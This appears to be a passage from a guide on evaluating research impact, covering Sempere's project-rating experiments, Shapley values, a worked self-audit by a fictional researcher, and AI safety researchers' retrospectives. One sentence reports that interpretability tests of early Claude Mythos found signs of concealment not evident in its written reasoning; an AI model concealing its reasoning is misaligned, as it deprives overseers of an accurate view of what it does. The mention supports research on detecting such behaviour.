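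It is not yet clear whether the repair works. The staff member who described the hire said Forethought was still figuring it out and might not succeed. In an endorsement that Forethought quotes, Zach Freitas-Groff of the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy says Forethought's research is influencing how AI companies think about risks such as AI-enabled coups. He may well be in a position to know, but Forethought chose the quotation to promote itself, and it describes companies' thinking rather than their actions. Better evidence would be a safeguard that a company introduced after talking to Torges, and an account from someone there of what the company would have done otherwise.

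## Experiments in rating past projects by impact

Ruth's tests are for projects she has not started. A researcher can also look back at finished projects and ask which achieved the most. Nuño Sempere, a researcher in effective altruism, ran four experiments on this between 2020 and 2022. In the first two he rated other people's work himself, and in the last two he asked groups of six researchers to do it. Nobody knows the true impact of the work, so he could not check the ratings against it. But the later experiments show how far people agree with each other and how consistent each person's own ratings are.

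### One researcher's posts

In *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work*, Sempere rated all the research that Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, had posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong by 2020. He wanted to find out how hard it is to judge finished research. If people could do it well, funders could reward valuable projects after completion, and forecasters could try to predict the ratings of projects that hadn't started.

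He started with intuition. He gave each project a number and checked that the numbers worked as exchange rates, so that he would be willing to swap one project rated 10 for ten projects rated 1. Next he scored each project from 0 to 4 on a rubric. Finally he combined the two results, paying most attention to projects on which they disagreed. The rubric had 17 items, which fall roughly into four groups:

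- The problem: scale (how many people the project affects), importance to those people, tractability (the chance of success) and neglectedness (how little attention the area gets).
- The work: how far readers can trust its conclusions, whether it looks like a good idea under many different assumptions, its novelty, how easily a motivated reader can understand it, how long it took, and the quality of the output.
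- The response: whether the author would find out if the project was going wrong, its connections with earlier and later work, readers' engagement, and how directly it could make the world better.
- The author: whether the project resolved the author's own confusions, built career capital, and suited the author.

Sempere put the rubric together quickly and found some items awkward to apply. It is hard to say how tractable a piece of theory was, or how likely a project was to succeed once you know that it did. The rubric's items for connections and engagement come closest to covering what other people did because of the project, but neither measures whether anyone made a different decision.

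His unit was the "quality-adjusted research paper", or Q, which he divided into thousandths (mQ). He fixed its size with examples:

| Value | Example |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 mQ | A particularly thoughtful comment on a blog post |
| 10 mQ | A particularly good blog post |
| 100 mQ | A fairly valuable paper |
| 1 Q | A particularly valuable paper |
| 10 to 100 Q | The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute |
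| 100 to 1,000 Q or more | A bestseller on a valuable topic, such as *Superintelligence* |
| 1,000 Q or more | Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory |

The unit made the task easier because Sempere could compare each project with a fixed example instead of with every other project, and move up or down in steps of ten. But the examples are only his intuitions. Someone who thinks a research agenda is worth two good papers, rather than ten or a hundred, would get very different totals.

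He also rated the experiment itself. His intuition was 10 mQ and the rubric gave 7.5, but he settled on 6 after comparing it with similar projects he had rated 5 and 7. Since 6 is lower than both initial estimates, the comparison mattered more than either of them.

### Turning 17 scores into one number

Sempere thought the rubric items should multiply. A project that could help a million people but has no chance of success is worth nothing, yet adding up its scores would still give it credit for scale. He also suspected that his scores worked like logarithms, with each extra point standing for several times as many people and not for a fixed number more. To multiply quantities when you only have their logarithms, you add the logarithms and then exponentiate the sum:

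> scale × tractability × neglectedness = exp(log scale + log tractability + log neglectedness)

The results did not match his intuitions. He doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that exponentiating the summed scores turns small differences into huge ones. If one project scores one point higher than another on all 17 items, its sum is 17 higher, and exponentiating makes it about 24 million times as valuable.

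After trying several alternatives he chose a much gentler formula, in which *s* is the sum of the scores:

> value = 100 × (*s* / 100)³

Doubling the sum now multiplies the value by eight. A sum of 20 gives 0.8 and a sum of 40 gives 6.4, on a scale where a particularly good forum post gets about 10. Sempere argues that the formula will make different errors from his intuition, so combining the two should be more accurate than using either alone. But he picked the formula because it agreed with his intuition, which weakens the argument. Also, if all 17 items count equally, the formula can't give more than about 31, far less than he thought Gooen's best project was worth.

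He mentions a simpler option, which Charity Entrepreneurship uses. The rater works out how many standard deviations a project is above or below the average on each item, then adds up the results.

### What the ratings showed, and Gooen's objections

Sempere gave many of Gooen's posts very low ratings and thought some had been useful only because they kept Gooen motivated. The projects he rated highly usually belonged to clusters in which each project built on the last. For example, two early posts that got few upvotes and unhelpful comments described ideas that later became Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain quantities. This made Sempere trust authors' own hunches slightly more and readers' reactions slightly less, although he admits he noticed these posts only because Guesstimate succeeded.

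Sempere estimated Guesstimate's value at 10 to 100 Q or more, which outweighed everything else on the list combined. Without it, the next project, a forecasting platform called Foretold, outweighed all the rest. He reached the Guesstimate figure by guessing the average value of the roughly 17,000 models people had built with the tool, which works out to about 0.6 to 6 mQ each. Many of those models could be abandoned experiments, so the average may be far too high, but even a tenth of the 10 Q estimate would equal 100 particularly good blog posts.

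Gooen commented on a draft, and Sempere printed the objections in full. Gooen thought the draft's claim that "most projects are fairly valueless" was bold for so little work, since Sempere had not interviewed anyone about the results. He also warned that rubrics tend to make readers overconfident, even when the person using them is not. He added that the low-rated posts might have been worth writing, because a new subject has a small chance of becoming the author's next main area, even if most lead nowhere. There were many of these posts, but they may have taken up a small share of his research time.

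The lack of interviews is the most serious problem. One reader who made a better decision because of an obscure post could be worth more than all its upvotes, and scoring the post from 0 to 4 wouldn't reveal that. Gooen's point about bets is compatible with the ratings, because it concerns what he could have expected, while the ratings concern what happened. He had also suggested and advised on the project, which could have made Sempere kinder to him. Gooen said afterwards that he gave the ratings little weight, but that if Guesstimate really was so much more important, he would probably spend more time on software.

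### Ten prize-winning posts

In *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (2021), Sempere rated ten posts that had won prizes in 2017 and 2018. This time he explained how a post was meant to have an impact if that was unclear, and gave ranges that he thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Where he could, he rated a project separately from the post about it. When the unit made little sense for a project, he instead estimated how much money the project had moved to charities.

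| Subject of the post | The project | The post |
|---|---|---|
| A $100,000 donor lottery, in which one winner decides where the money goes | 500 to 4,000 mQ | 50 to 250 mQ |
| A charity's hiring round | −70 to −5 mQ | 0 to 30 mQ |
| A critique of the climate charity Cool Earth | Rated with the post | −5 to 20 mQ |
| A plan for a meat-substitute company | 0 to 20 mQ | 0 to 20 mQ |
| A review of AI safety charities | Rated with the post | 40 to 800 mQ |
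| Mental health as a cause | Rated with the post | 0 to 100 mQ |
| A scheme to get donations matched on Facebook | $130,000 to $230,000 | Not rated |
| A survey of effective altruists' priorities | Not rated | 0 to 20 mQ |
| A conference in Boston | $100 to $350,000 | $0 to $500 |
| Whether companies keep animal welfare promises | Rated with the post | 0 to 100 mQ |

The hiring round shows why it helps to rate the project and the post separately. The charity made two job offers. One candidate declined and the other left or failed within months, so Sempere counted the applicants' and staff's time as a loss. But at least one other charity later relied on the post when planning its own hiring.

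Some of the ranges are too wide to be much use. The top of the conference's range is 3,500 times the bottom, which Sempere calls absurd and blames on making up too many numbers. His summary also contains slips. It puts the hiring round at −70 to 5 mQ, which allows for a small benefit that his reasoning rules out, and it gives the meat-substitute project 1 to 50 mQ instead of 0 to 20. After readers commented, he accepted that he had been wrong about three of the ten. One mistake was to ignore what the charity had learned from its failed hiring round. He expected there were more errors that nobody had noticed.

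Doing the arithmetic exposed a conflict between his assumptions. He had credited new staff at one young organisation with 10 to 50 mQ a month, but his figures for an established AI safety organisation came to only 2 to 15 mQ per person. Either the young organisation was unusually productive or one of the estimates was wrong. He probably would not have noticed the conflict if he had just called both organisations valuable.

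Sempere argues that ranges this wide still allow comparisons. For example, he was unsure about both the animal welfare analysis and the meat-substitute post, but would rather have the first. He adds that time matters too, so a researcher who could finish 50 projects worth 10 mQ each in the time one worth 100 mQ takes should choose the smaller projects.

### Dividing the credit

Most of these projects needed several people. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes a donor who gives $1 million to charities she would never have found without two organisations, one that introduced her to effective altruism and one that recommended the charities. The donation required all three, but if each claims the full $1 million, their claims add up to $3 million.

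Sempere divided the credit using Shapley values, which come from game theory. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, illustrate the idea with two farmers moving a rock that is too heavy for either to move alone. The first to arrive can't move it, so the second makes all the difference. The Shapley value is each person's average contribution over every possible order of arrival, so each farmer gets half the credit.

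Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, applies this to two donors, Alice and Bob. Each has $1,000, and a project that needs $2,000 would produce 15 units of value. Alice's share is

> ½ × (value of Alice alone − value of nobody) + ½ × (value of both − value of Bob alone) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 15 = 7.5

Bob's share is also 7.5, so the shares add up to 15, while their counterfactual impacts are 15 each and add up to 30. Counterfactual impacts can also add up to too little when people can replace each other. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so it would have existed without either of them and each had a counterfactual impact of zero. Their Shapley values are half each. If one employer could hire any of three equally good and otherwise idle applicants for a job worth 100 units, the employer's Shapley value is 75 units and each applicant's is about 8.

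Sempere thinks people should also use these shares to decide what to do. Suppose Alice and Bob could each spend their $1,000 on a separate project worth 10 units. If both try to maximise their counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project, because each counts all 15 of its units, and the world gets 15 units. If they compare Shapley values instead, each counts only 7.5 units for the joint project, so they choose the separate projects and the world gets 20.

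*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time (2026)* takes the opposite view, which it credits to the philosopher Derek Parfit. If two people save two lives together, and neither could have saved anyone alone, each should count two lives. This is clearly right if Bob has already paid and can't get his money back. Alice then chooses between adding 15 units and adding 10, and if she counts the first option as 7.5, her Shapley value, she will wrongly choose the second. Shapley values are more useful when people are still deciding together, or when a funder wants to add up several people's ratings without counting anything twice.

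They are also hard to calculate. Côté and Steuwer think evaluators of aid projects never have enough information, since they would need to know what every combination of contributors would have achieved. In his ratings, Sempere instead estimated the counterfactual value and divided it by the number of people or organisations he considered necessary. That number is a judgement call, because if a friend had to persuade the $1 million donor to attend her first meeting, counting the friend would reduce everyone's share from a third to a quarter.

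### When several people rate the same work

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers he respected to rate 15 works, which ranged from a forum comment to Shannon's paper. Using an app, they compared two works at a time and estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second. Each researcher spent one to two hours on this. Sempere had hoped to use the average as a unit of research value that others could build on.

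The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse rated the most valuable work about 126,000 times as valuable as the least (5.1 orders of magnitude), while Gavin Leech put the factor at about 4 trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude). Leech defended a range of this size in a comment. He argued that a very short wiki article has perhaps 100,000 times fewer readers than *Superintelligence*, covers a topic 1,000 times less important, and makes 1,000 times fewer new points. Together, these differences come to 11 orders of magnitude. Another commenter referred to an argument that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of at most 10 to 100. Multiplying guesses as Leech does can produce almost any number, but readership does vary as much as he says, so the narrower range is not obviously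 right for research.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another (2 × 100 × 2, through two works in between), but he said 33 when he compared the two directly. Leech had tried hard to be consistent, yet one of his ratios was 10 by one route and 50,000 by another. Sempere caused some of this inconsistency by not saying whether "value" meant counterfactual value, Shapley value or total value.

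Linch Zhang, one of the six, objected that he had very little intuition about the impact of a piece of research unless he had thought about it deeply. He thinks most of the impact comes from a few specific events, such as one funder making a better decision because of a report. If so, a rater who doesn't know about such an event will be wrong by a huge factor, however carefully they compare. Gooen saw the same weakness in the ratings of his posts.

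Later that year Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tried again with nine grants and six raters, four of whom had taken part in the earlier experiment. They were to judge what had happened, not what Open Philanthropy could have expected, because Sempere worried that hindsight would distort any attempt to reconstruct expectations. Most used both the pairwise app and a tree. In the tree, they compared each grant with a typical one of its kind, then compared the typical grants with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The two methods often gave 90% ranges that did not overlap for the same rater and grant.

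The raters then saw their two sets of answers side by side, gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and guessed again. Before the discussion, one of them gave 71% of the total value to a single grant, for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. Afterwards the six mostly agreed, but only in the sense that their ranges overlapped, and some ranges were wide enough to overlap with almost any other. For one grant, one range was 48 to 90 and another was 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere treats the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy, because the raters may have shared useful facts or just given in to each other.

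The experiment took an estimated 20 to 40 hours of people's time. For important decisions, Sempere recommends estimating each step on the path to impact instead. He tried this for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the organisation behind the Oxford grant, using Dafoe's published theory of impact. He guessed a 12% chance of AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder, and an improvement of five percentage points in the chance of things going well. Multiplying these gives about 0.16%. Sempere's own answer is half that, apparently because he mistakenly also multiplied by the 50% chance of success he had started from. When he used ranges instead of single numbers, he got 0.52%. These figures are no more certain than the ratings, but readers can see which guess to dispute and can check the arithmetic.

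*Austin's Scores* describes how Austin judged a set of finished forecasting projects. He attributed almost all the value to three of them, two of which he had doubted when they first applied for funding. He was more confident about the order of the projects than about their dollar values, which he could imagine changing by a factor of two. He noticed that his ratings drifted towards the time and money spent on a project and away from what it had achieved. His results fit Sempere's finding that a few projects matter far more than the rest. But neither man measured impact, and a scale with tenfold steps makes a lopsided result more likely.

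### Rating your own projects

None of these experiments tested a method for people rating their own work, but the problems they ran into suggest one:

1. List your finished projects with the hours each one took.
2. Choose a reference project and rate the others as multiples of it.
3. Record what you expected separately from what happened.
4. Ask someone else to rate the same list.
5. Only then compare the ratings with your statement.

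Ruth goes through her calendar and lists eight projects from the two years before she wrote her statement. Together, the projects took 1,200 hours. If she had listed them from memory, she would have left out the failures.

For her reference she picks a collection of two-person approval rules from banks and gives it a 10. It is in the middle of the list, and she knows who has used it. She thinks her rules for a city's camera system, which the council adopted, were ten times as valuable as the reference, and a course she taught to junior civil servants three times as valuable. These answers imply that the camera rules were worth 3.3 times as much as the course, which she checks by comparing the two directly. If she had said 20, she would need to work out which answer was wrong. When she can't tell, she can take the geometric mean of the conflicting ratios (here, about 8), as Sempere's app does.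 She counts the whole difference each project made instead of dividing it among her colleagues, because she is choosing her own next project, not adding up a team's results.

In a separate column, she writes what each project could reasonably have been expected to achieve at the time. She uses old proposals and emails because her memory of what she expected has probably changed since she learned the result.

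An outside rating helps most when the researcher has a reason to rate a project generously. Ruth spent 250 hours on a report about national procurement rules and first gives it a 20. Her colleague, who has not seen her numbers, gives it a 2 and asks who has used it. She phones two officials who received it, and neither remembers it. She lowers her rating to 5 and suspects that, like Austin, she had been rating her own effort. A colleague's rating and a few phone calls are a reasonable substitute for a formal review, which would take longer to arrange. 80,000 Hours says in *How to quantify research quality?* that it is hard to get external evaluations more often than every six months, and that the results arrive months after the work.

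Ruth leaves the statement until last because she would otherwise be tempted to give higher ratings to projects that support her current plan. The colleague then judges how well each project fits the statement, without seeing the final ratings. Since all eight projects are older than the statement, the colleague considers whether another project of the same kind would advance one of the statement's links.

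| Project | Hours | Rating | Rating per 100 hours | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for a city's camera system | 200 | 100 | 50 | Good |
| Course for junior civil servants | 300 | 30 | 10 | Poor |
| Journal article on concentration of power | 150 | 10 | 6.7 | Poor |
| Collection of approval rules from banks | 100 | 10 | 10 | Good |
| Report on national procurement rules | 250 | 5 | 2 | Good |
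| Two conference talks | 80 | 3 | 3.8 | Poor |
| Newspaper article on AI surveillance | 60 | 1 | 1.7 | Poor |
| Trial of an AI tool for reading contracts | 60 | 1 | 1.7 | Poor |

The camera rules account for 62.5% of the total value (100 out of 160) and took 17% of the hours. Ruth should not conclude that 1,200 hours of similar work would have produced 600 units, because the council needed only one set of rules. The top project on any list is also likely to be there partly through luck or a generous rating. If the camera rules were worth 33, they would account for about 35% of the total and be barely ahead of the course. Conclusions about the lower half of the list are more robust. The last four projects took 450 hours and produced 10 units, so even if each was worth three times Ruth's rating, they were a poor use of more than a third of her time.

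### Comparing the ratings with the statement

Each combination of rating and fit suggests something different about the projects or the statement.

| | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | Do more of this work if the conditions are similar | Ask whether the statement leaves out a route to impact |
| Low rating | Find out which link failed | Stop, unless the project was a cheap bet |

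The camera rules had a high rating and a good fit, which supports the plan to write the clause report, since both projects give lawyers a text they can copy. But the council had asked Ruth for the rules, while nobody at the ministry has asked for a clause, which is one more reason to look for an official who will.

The course is harder to reconcile with Ruth's statement. It was her second most valuable project because several participants went on to write their departments' guidance on AI, yet none of her five links involves training anyone. She may have overlooked a good way of limiting who can direct AI systems, so she should draft a second statement about training officials. If the course had been valuable for an unrelated reason, such as helping participants get promoted, she could leave the statement unchanged and accept that she sometimes does good work outside it.

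A low rating with a good fit can mean that the project went badly or that the plan behind it is wrong. The procurement report, like the clause report, was meant to give officials rules to adopt, but it arrived after they had decided, and they didn't read it. The link that failed was "the procurement team reads it", which Ruth has since tried to fix with a March draft. If the officials had read the report carefully and rejected it, she would have needed to lower her estimate for adoption, which is already only 20%. One failure is weak evidence, but if several well-fitting projects fail at the same link, she should change the statement. She should also check that enough time has passed, since a recent project may have a low rating only because nobody has had a chance to use it.

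The bank rules are a borderline case. They fit well but scored only 10. They took just 100 hours, though, so they produced as much impact per hour as the course. Ruth would be wrong to treat them as a failure just because their total score is low.

The newspaper article and the contract-reading tool both have a rating of 1 and a poor fit, but their entries in Ruth's column of expectations differ. Before testing the tool, she wrote that it had a one in five chance of saving her enough reading to be worth 50 units. That is an expected value of 10 units for 60 hours, a better rate than any project on the list except the camera rules. Her guess may have been too hopeful, but the trial was sensible even though it failed. She can find no note of anyone who was supposed to act on the article. She decides to stop writing newspaper articles and to keep the exploratory week she has planned for November.

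## What researchers found when they audited their own work

Ruth is a fictional example, so her audit goes smoothly. Real researchers who look back over their work seldom have a list of projects with hours and ratings, or an old statement to compare it with. They usually write from memory, often after something has gone wrong, and post the result on a forum or blog.

Such an account is a case report. It can show that a failure happens and what it was like from the inside, but not how common it is, because people who quietly left the field, or who had little to regret, rarely publish one. The accounts may also lean towards bad news. In *PhD*, a retrospective on his doctorate, Eugene Vinitsky warns that he is much better at spotting mistakes than successes, so his list is mostly mistakes even though he loved the degree.

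### Nine failures

Together, the accounts and guides describe nine failures. Researchers report seven from their own experience. The other two, about decision-makers, are supported mainly by argument.

| Failure | How it looks in writing | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons came after the choice | The chain changes under criticism but the project never does | Name a result that would make you choose another project |
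| The theory is too broad | It would justify any project in the field | Find a project you wanted to do that it rules out |
| No decision-maker sees the output | The last verb is "publish" | Ask two intended readers whether they have read it |
| The research fills a gap but affects no decision | "No one has studied this" is the only reason given | Write down what a reader would do after each possible result |
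| Preparation never ends | Every entry for months is reading or a course | Set a date for a first output, and say what you will do if you miss it |
| The theory is borrowed | The writer can repeat it but not defend it | Explain it from memory to someone who doubts it |
| Papers or upvotes have replaced the goal | The audit counts publications and votes | Cross those numbers out and see what is left |
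| Others would have done the work | The writer takes full credit for a job that was easy to fill | Ask who would have done it instead, and how well |
| The plan keeps changing | There are more plans than finished projects | Ask what has happened since the last version to justify a new one |

### Reasons that came after the choice

An AI safety researcher gave a workshop talk in Paris that first described how AI could cause a catastrophe and then presented interpretability research, without linking the two. When someone in the audience asked what the point of the research was, the speaker froze and could say only that interpretability gives people a better understanding. The speaker did not find this answer convincing either.

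The speaker had spent months telling other people they could work on interpretability. Later, the speaker worked backward from what would have to happen to prevent a disaster and found that none of the steps led back to the research. The speaker then moved into policy and governance.

An audit can reveal that a researcher has no good reason for a project even when someone else has one. The speaker says the criticism is mostly of their own way of engaging with interpretability, which may still have a path to impact. A reader of the account suggested that interpretability might let people tell a well-aligned AI from a misaligned one, and cited Anthropic's tests of early versions of Claude Mythos. In those tests, analysis of the model's internal activity showed signs of concealment that its written reasoning left ambiguous.

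Researchers can hold on to a weak justification for years if they have nothing to replace it with. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Alex Turner describes becoming excited about a new theory of how people form values, then growing much more pessimistic about several older approaches to alignment, even though the theory gave him no specific objections to them. He suspects that he had never had much hope for them and could admit it only once he had another reason to be hopeful. If he is right, researchers should sketch their next-best project before they audit the current one, because having an alternative will make the audit more honest.

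In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, written around the end of 2023, software engineer Jay Bailey says that his goal was to get into the MATS fellowship, when it should have been to do good research in a particular subfield. The fellowship was a means to research, but he had treated it as the outcome. Because a place with almost any mentor would have met his goal, he applied to a wide variety of them, and he was not very excited about the work he ended up with.

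### Research that no decision depends on

In *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*, Aird tells participants that a lot of research has at least one of six faults:

1. It is inaccurate.
2. It is unclearly written.
3. It is irrelevant to any important topic.
4. It is irrelevant to any important decision.
5. Key decision-makers would find it hard to use.
6. Key decision-makers never see it.

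Academic reviewers look mainly for the first two faults, so a paper can satisfy reviewers and still have any of the other four. Aird doesn't estimate how much research has each fault.

The fourth fault is the one in the worm study, which the researcher could defend only by pointing to a gap in the literature. None of the retrospectives describes such a project. The closest example is the impression of an outsider, a business analyst used to seeing every analysis feed into some decision. The analyst contacted cost-effectiveness experts whose work they admired, and found them obsessed with the research but almost indifferent to whether it changed anything.

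Somewhat better evidence comes from international development. Devex's *3 ways of creating impactful research* describes how 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, traced what happened to its research between 2015 and 2020. 3ie collected more than 170 stories of people using evidence from 102 studies, and published 50 of them. It reports that choosing a relevant question was what mattered in almost all cases. This fits Aird's argument, but 3ie was looking at stories of success. These exclude studies that asked equally relevant questions but were ignored, so they can't show how much a relevant question raises the chance that research is used.

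Filling a gap in the research is sometimes worthwhile. Abraham Rowe worked on animal welfare for most of the decade he reviews in *Reflections on a decade of trying to have an impact* (2024). He published four or five papers, and thinks the most important one estimated how many insects farmers raise for food and animal feed. He does not consider it particularly insightful, but it mattered because nobody else had published anything like it and people writing about the subject needed a figure to cite. "No one has studied this" is a better reason to do a project when the researcher can name people who already need the answer.

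The sixth fault, that decision-makers never see the work, also rests mostly on argument. *A lot of EA orientated research doesn't seem sufficiently …*, an EA Forum post, calls for more effort to get research to decision-makers and make sure they use it. Its author gives no examples, to avoid antagonising anyone, so readers can't check the claim. Someone who works in AI governance estimates that roughly 0% of decision-makers read academic research, and adds that decision-makers don't know where to find it. This is also an anecdote, but if it is roughly true, a paper reaches an official only through a briefing or a person, and a theory of impact that ends with publication leaves out that step.

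Work can also reach decision-makers who do not think they have the problem it is meant to solve. A philosophy graduate in Canada worked as a software developer for about five years, then took a master's degree in international affairs, planning to help machine learning researchers and policymakers understand each other. The need seemed real because the teachers and officials the developer met did not know what backpropagation (the basic method for training neural networks) was. The developer sent a senior official summaries of safety research every couple of weeks and got a summer placement in government. A year after the placement ended, none of the developer's applications had led to an interview.

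In a postmortem, the developer admits to giving too little thought to one link, which was convincing researchers or officials that they were talking past each other. At least one side had to believe this before anyone would hire a person to fix it. The developer had planned to show it in interviews, with examples from government reports and hearings, but needed a better plan for getting an interview. It is hard to be sure that this link was the one that failed, because there were also few jobs, and the developer had assumed there would be some.

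The developer still can't reconcile these results with the praise from PhD students and officials, who had kept saying things like "you sound super-qualified". But people can admire a candidate without thinking they need what the candidate offers. Candidates could test whether people need them by asking for a small commitment, such as an hour to brief an official's colleagues or a day of paid work.

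### Preparation and borrowed theories

Another researcher finished a contract at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute one September, unsure whether the institute was right that no other kind of alignment research had a chance. The researcher planned to read, think, write and talk to people until the answer became clearer but, seeing that this might take forever, decided to stop and re-evaluate at the end of the month.

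When the deadline came, the contractor still didn't know what to do next, but felt a little more thinking would settle it. The contractor set no new deadline. Over the next two months, work slowed almost to a halt, and the contractor began to avoid people out of embarrassment.

The deadline failed because it had no consequence. The contractor had planned only to "re-evaluate", which meant doing more of the same, whereas Ruth has written down that she will switch to audit capacity if two auditors give her bad news. The contractor made progress after they stopped requiring an answer. Unable to choose skills to suit a future research direction, they decided to learn whatever someone was offering to teach, and in January joined ARENA, a machine learning engineering course in London. They developed their half-formed ideas in conversations there, and turned one into a project during a weekend of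 coding with another researcher.

Turner's preparation lasted longer and looked more respectable. He studied analysis, geometry and topology, partly out of interest and partly because he felt he had to catch up with the thinkers he admired. In the summer of 2019 a colleague suggested that he put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. He felt unready and told himself it made more sense to read more papers first. He now calls this a rationalisation, because nobody feels ready for that task.

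One reader thought Turner was being too hard on himself, because PhD students normally have to catch up with people who know more and defer to them at first. Beginners who hear these described as mistakes may do the opposite. That warning is fair, but it isn't a reason to put off drawing the picture. A student who draws a bad one in the first month can use the blank parts to decide what to study.

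A borrowed theory does the most damage when no particular person is responsible for it. A mathematics student who had joined effective altruism in 2012 later heard that the movement was "talent-constrained", meaning short of skilled people, and assumed that one of its organisations would hire her. She stopped trying to do well in her degree. She had already given up political work because she had the impression that the movement didn't value it. In the year after her degree and a summer internship, she applied for only about seven jobs, all at effective altruist organisations, and reached the last stage four times without being hired. She started her first regular job, as a data analyst in the civil service, almost three years after graduating, and was much happier there.

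80,000 Hours had been advising people to keep their options open and have a fallback plan, but she had followed the version of its advice that people in the movement repeated to each other. She says her mistake was to ask a vague authority, "the community", a vague question, "What should I be doing?". She doesn't think deferring was necessarily a mistake. She would now break the question into parts, such as which problems matter most, which roles are promising and which of them suit her, and decide whose judgement to trust on each. Other people may know more than she does about the first two, but there are no experts on which jobs she is good at.

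### Papers, upvotes and replaceable work

Turner also worried about upvotes, winning arguments, and leaving openings for critics. He chose familiar problems with clear boundaries because it felt good to prove new theorems, and his thesis contains 281 of them, according to his research page. By 2022 he thought he should have dropped his two main subjects much earlier. One was impact measures, which penalise an AI system for large side effects. The other was a mathematical theory of why systems with many different goals would tend to seek power.

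To show how little the work on power-seeking mattered, Turner imagined a future history in which alignment "might not have been solved except for" it, and found this implausible. Another researcher disagreed. They thought the theory could help people build systems without power-seeking tendencies, and had often shown the paper to colleagues at DeepMind, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than older, informal writing. Turner had left this outcome out of his assessment. His test is also very harsh, since hardly any single line of research would pass it, and he conceded that such reframing makes it easy to diminish a research approach.

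In October 2024 he criticised the same theorems for a different reason, because his beliefs about AI had changed. He now thinks the papers wrongly treat an AI system's reward as its goal, and he sometimes fantasises about retracting one of them so that it stops misleading people. If he is right, the colleague's evidence counts against the paper, because a misleading paper does more harm the more people it persuades.

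Rowe's account deals most directly with work that others would have done anyway. He ran campaigns for the charity Mercy For Animals to make companies adopt better standards for chickens, and thinks he may have given a few million animals a slightly less painful death. But the charity found campaigners easily and would have hired another good one in his place. He doesn't estimate how well that person would have done, so he calls the effect of his campaigns unclear. He discounts much of his four years as chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities for a similar reason, although the number of staff in its legal structure grew from about 10 to more than 100. He gives himself more credit for three organisations he co-founded or helped to found, which he thinks would probably not exist without him.

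Aird's workshop adds three failures that can happen even when research is good and has some impact. The researcher could have done even better research, could have achieved more through something other than research, or may not be building towards excellence. Bailey ran into the second failure when he joined an interpretability project led by Joseph Bloom, a stronger researcher. Bailey struggled with the research and eventually took over engineering tasks that Bloom had been putting off. He illustrates why this helped by supposing that Bloom is five times as productive as he is at research and twice as productive at engineering. An hour of Bailey's engineering then saves Bloom half an hour, which is enough time for Bloom to do research that would take Bailey two and a half hours.

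### Plans that keep changing

Ajeya Cotra spent more than nine years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *I'm never satisfied* (2026), she describes her work there as a cycle. She would throw herself into a grand vision, and realise 6 to 18 months later that she could achieve only a small part of it and that its theory of change had big holes. She would then spend two to four months hating her work and searching for something better. On those figures, this period took up 10% to 40% of each cycle.

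The visions included community building, forecasting when advanced AI would arrive, alignment research agendas and grantmaking. She wrote dozens of other vision documents that never became projects, and nothing she built lasted two years. She then moved to METR to work on risk assessment, but by the time of the essay she was questioning that work too. She asks who the audience for a risk report is, what they are supposed to do differently, and whether that will be enough and come in time.

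These are close to the questions that a good statement answers. Asking them before a project starts and again at a review improves the project, but a researcher who asks them every day will find it hard to get any work done.

Some of Cotra's changes may have been right, but we can't tell from the essay because nobody knows what the abandoned projects would have achieved. The researcher who froze in Paris also changed strategy about a dozen times in four years, and thinks it would be suspicious never to change. This researcher once argued publicly that AI evaluations might do more harm than good, partly because no company had to act on the results. Then the European Union's AI Act introduced legal limits, at least on paper, and the researcher's organisation now runs evaluations for the Act.

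That change followed an event that anyone can identify, but the holes Cotra found after a year or so may often have been there from the start. When a researcher wants to revise a plan and nothing in the world has changed since the last version, they have either noticed an old flaw or grown tired of the project. Tiredness is a poor reason to write a new vision document, while an old flaw is a reason to look harder at the beginning next time.

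### The harm an audit can do

In the first draft of a goodbye message to her colleagues, which she did not send, Cotra wrote that she had failed to add value for years and that whatever defects were responsible would probably make her fail in her next job too. Her manager, however, expected many of the roughly 45 people on the AI team to be worried about her leaving. A member of a student group in Tucson commented on her essay that the group had shared one of her talks from 2016 every semester, and suggested that others had found her work important without her knowing. People who audit themselves alone tend to miss such uses because users rarely write to thank them.

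The mathematics graduate drew a similar conclusion from even less evidence. While she was unemployed, she often wondered whether something was seriously wrong with her. She later decided that her rejections had needed no special explanation. If a good candidate has a 10% chance of getting each of these competitive jobs, the probability of seven rejections in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. She could learn almost nothing about herself from seven rejections, and would have learned much more from a few dozen applications.

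An audit can also end a project too early. When Bailey joined MATS, he had the chance to work on evaluations with Beth Barnes, but he left evaluations because he couldn't see how they would help. He didn't know that her team was already testing the unreleased GPT-4. Over the following year, GPT-4 came out, AI companies agreed to have their models tested, and the British government committed £100 million to an AI safety task force. The case that evaluations would help now looked much stronger, so he applied for jobs in the field, and the task force hired him.

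He forgives himself for not predicting how GPT-4 would change public opinion, but thinks he could have learned about the testing if he had talked to Barnes before deciding. His case suggests writing down the conditions for resuming an abandoned project as well as those for ending a current one. If he had written "I will reconsider evaluations if a leading company agrees to outside testing," he would have returned to them months earlier.

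Researchers can keep applying a lesson from an audit after the problem that prompted it has passed. After the months of fruitless thinking, the contractor from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed what they call an allergy to sitting down and thinking. They soon had to supervise four less experienced researchers, which largely required thinking, and the team worked for far too long on assumptions that turned out to be wrong. The contractor reports doing better with the next group after preparing a clearer plan.

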